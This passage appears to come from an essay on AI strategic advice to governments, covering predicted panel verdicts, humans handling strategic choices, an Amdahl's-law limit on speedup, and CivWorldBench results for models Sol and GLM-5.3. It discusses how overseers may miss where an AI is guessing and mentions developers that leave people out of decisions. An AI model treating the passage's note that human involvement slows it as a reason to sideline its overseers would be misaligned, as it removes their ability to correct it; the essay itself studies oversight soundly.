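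The problem is deeper if people construct their preferences as they think. A minister who spent the month with generals might value a broken cap at −120, while one who spent it with accident investigators might settle on −70. There would then be no single conclusion to predict until someone decided how she would spend the month, and whoever decided that could determine the answer. If she is also told that she would eventually say −120, she may adopt that number without doing the thinking that was supposed to justify it.

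Predicting a panel's conclusion is also a poor way to find considerations the panel would miss. If the experts would never think of small runs, a perfect forecast of their verdict wouldn't include small runs either.

### People in place of the missing part

When an AI is weak at one part of strategic judgment, the simplest remedy is to have people do that part. Greenblatt and Stastny give the example of AIs that people can safely defer to on everything except strategic choices. People could make those choices until a later AI was good enough. Greenblatt and Stastny expect this to become harder over time, because people will eventually be too slow.

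Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how quickly that happens. If AI does a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast as people, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose people keep a fifth of the work and an AI does the rest. If the AI is 20 times as fast as they are, the whole job goes 4.2 times as fast. If the AI is 500 times as fast, the job goes only about 5 times as fast. A cabinet with months to consider a treaty can easily accept this limit. It would be a much greater handicap in a crisis that lasted hours, or in a race with a developer that had left people out.

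*CivWorldBench* offers some evidence on whether a model can be given what it lacks. The researchers gave Sol a manual on the game's rules and typical behaviour, along with tools for calculating and taking notes, and its overall score rose from 27.7 to 51.2. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 70% on hidden rules and from 63% to 76% on the direction of interventions. Its accuracy on traits stayed at 56%, so the help filled some gaps but barely improved Sol's reading of its opponents. Diplomats who know a rival's leaders personally might help more than a manual, but the experiment didn't test that.

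People are most clearly suited to supplying values, because the ministers have the authority to decide what the country should accept. They are less reliable at finding crucial considerations, because a panel may miss the same objection the adviser missed. The ministers also have to know where to step in. If they judged GLM-5.3 by its forecasts of armies and treasuries, they would have no reason to suspect that it was guessing which civilization was aggressive.
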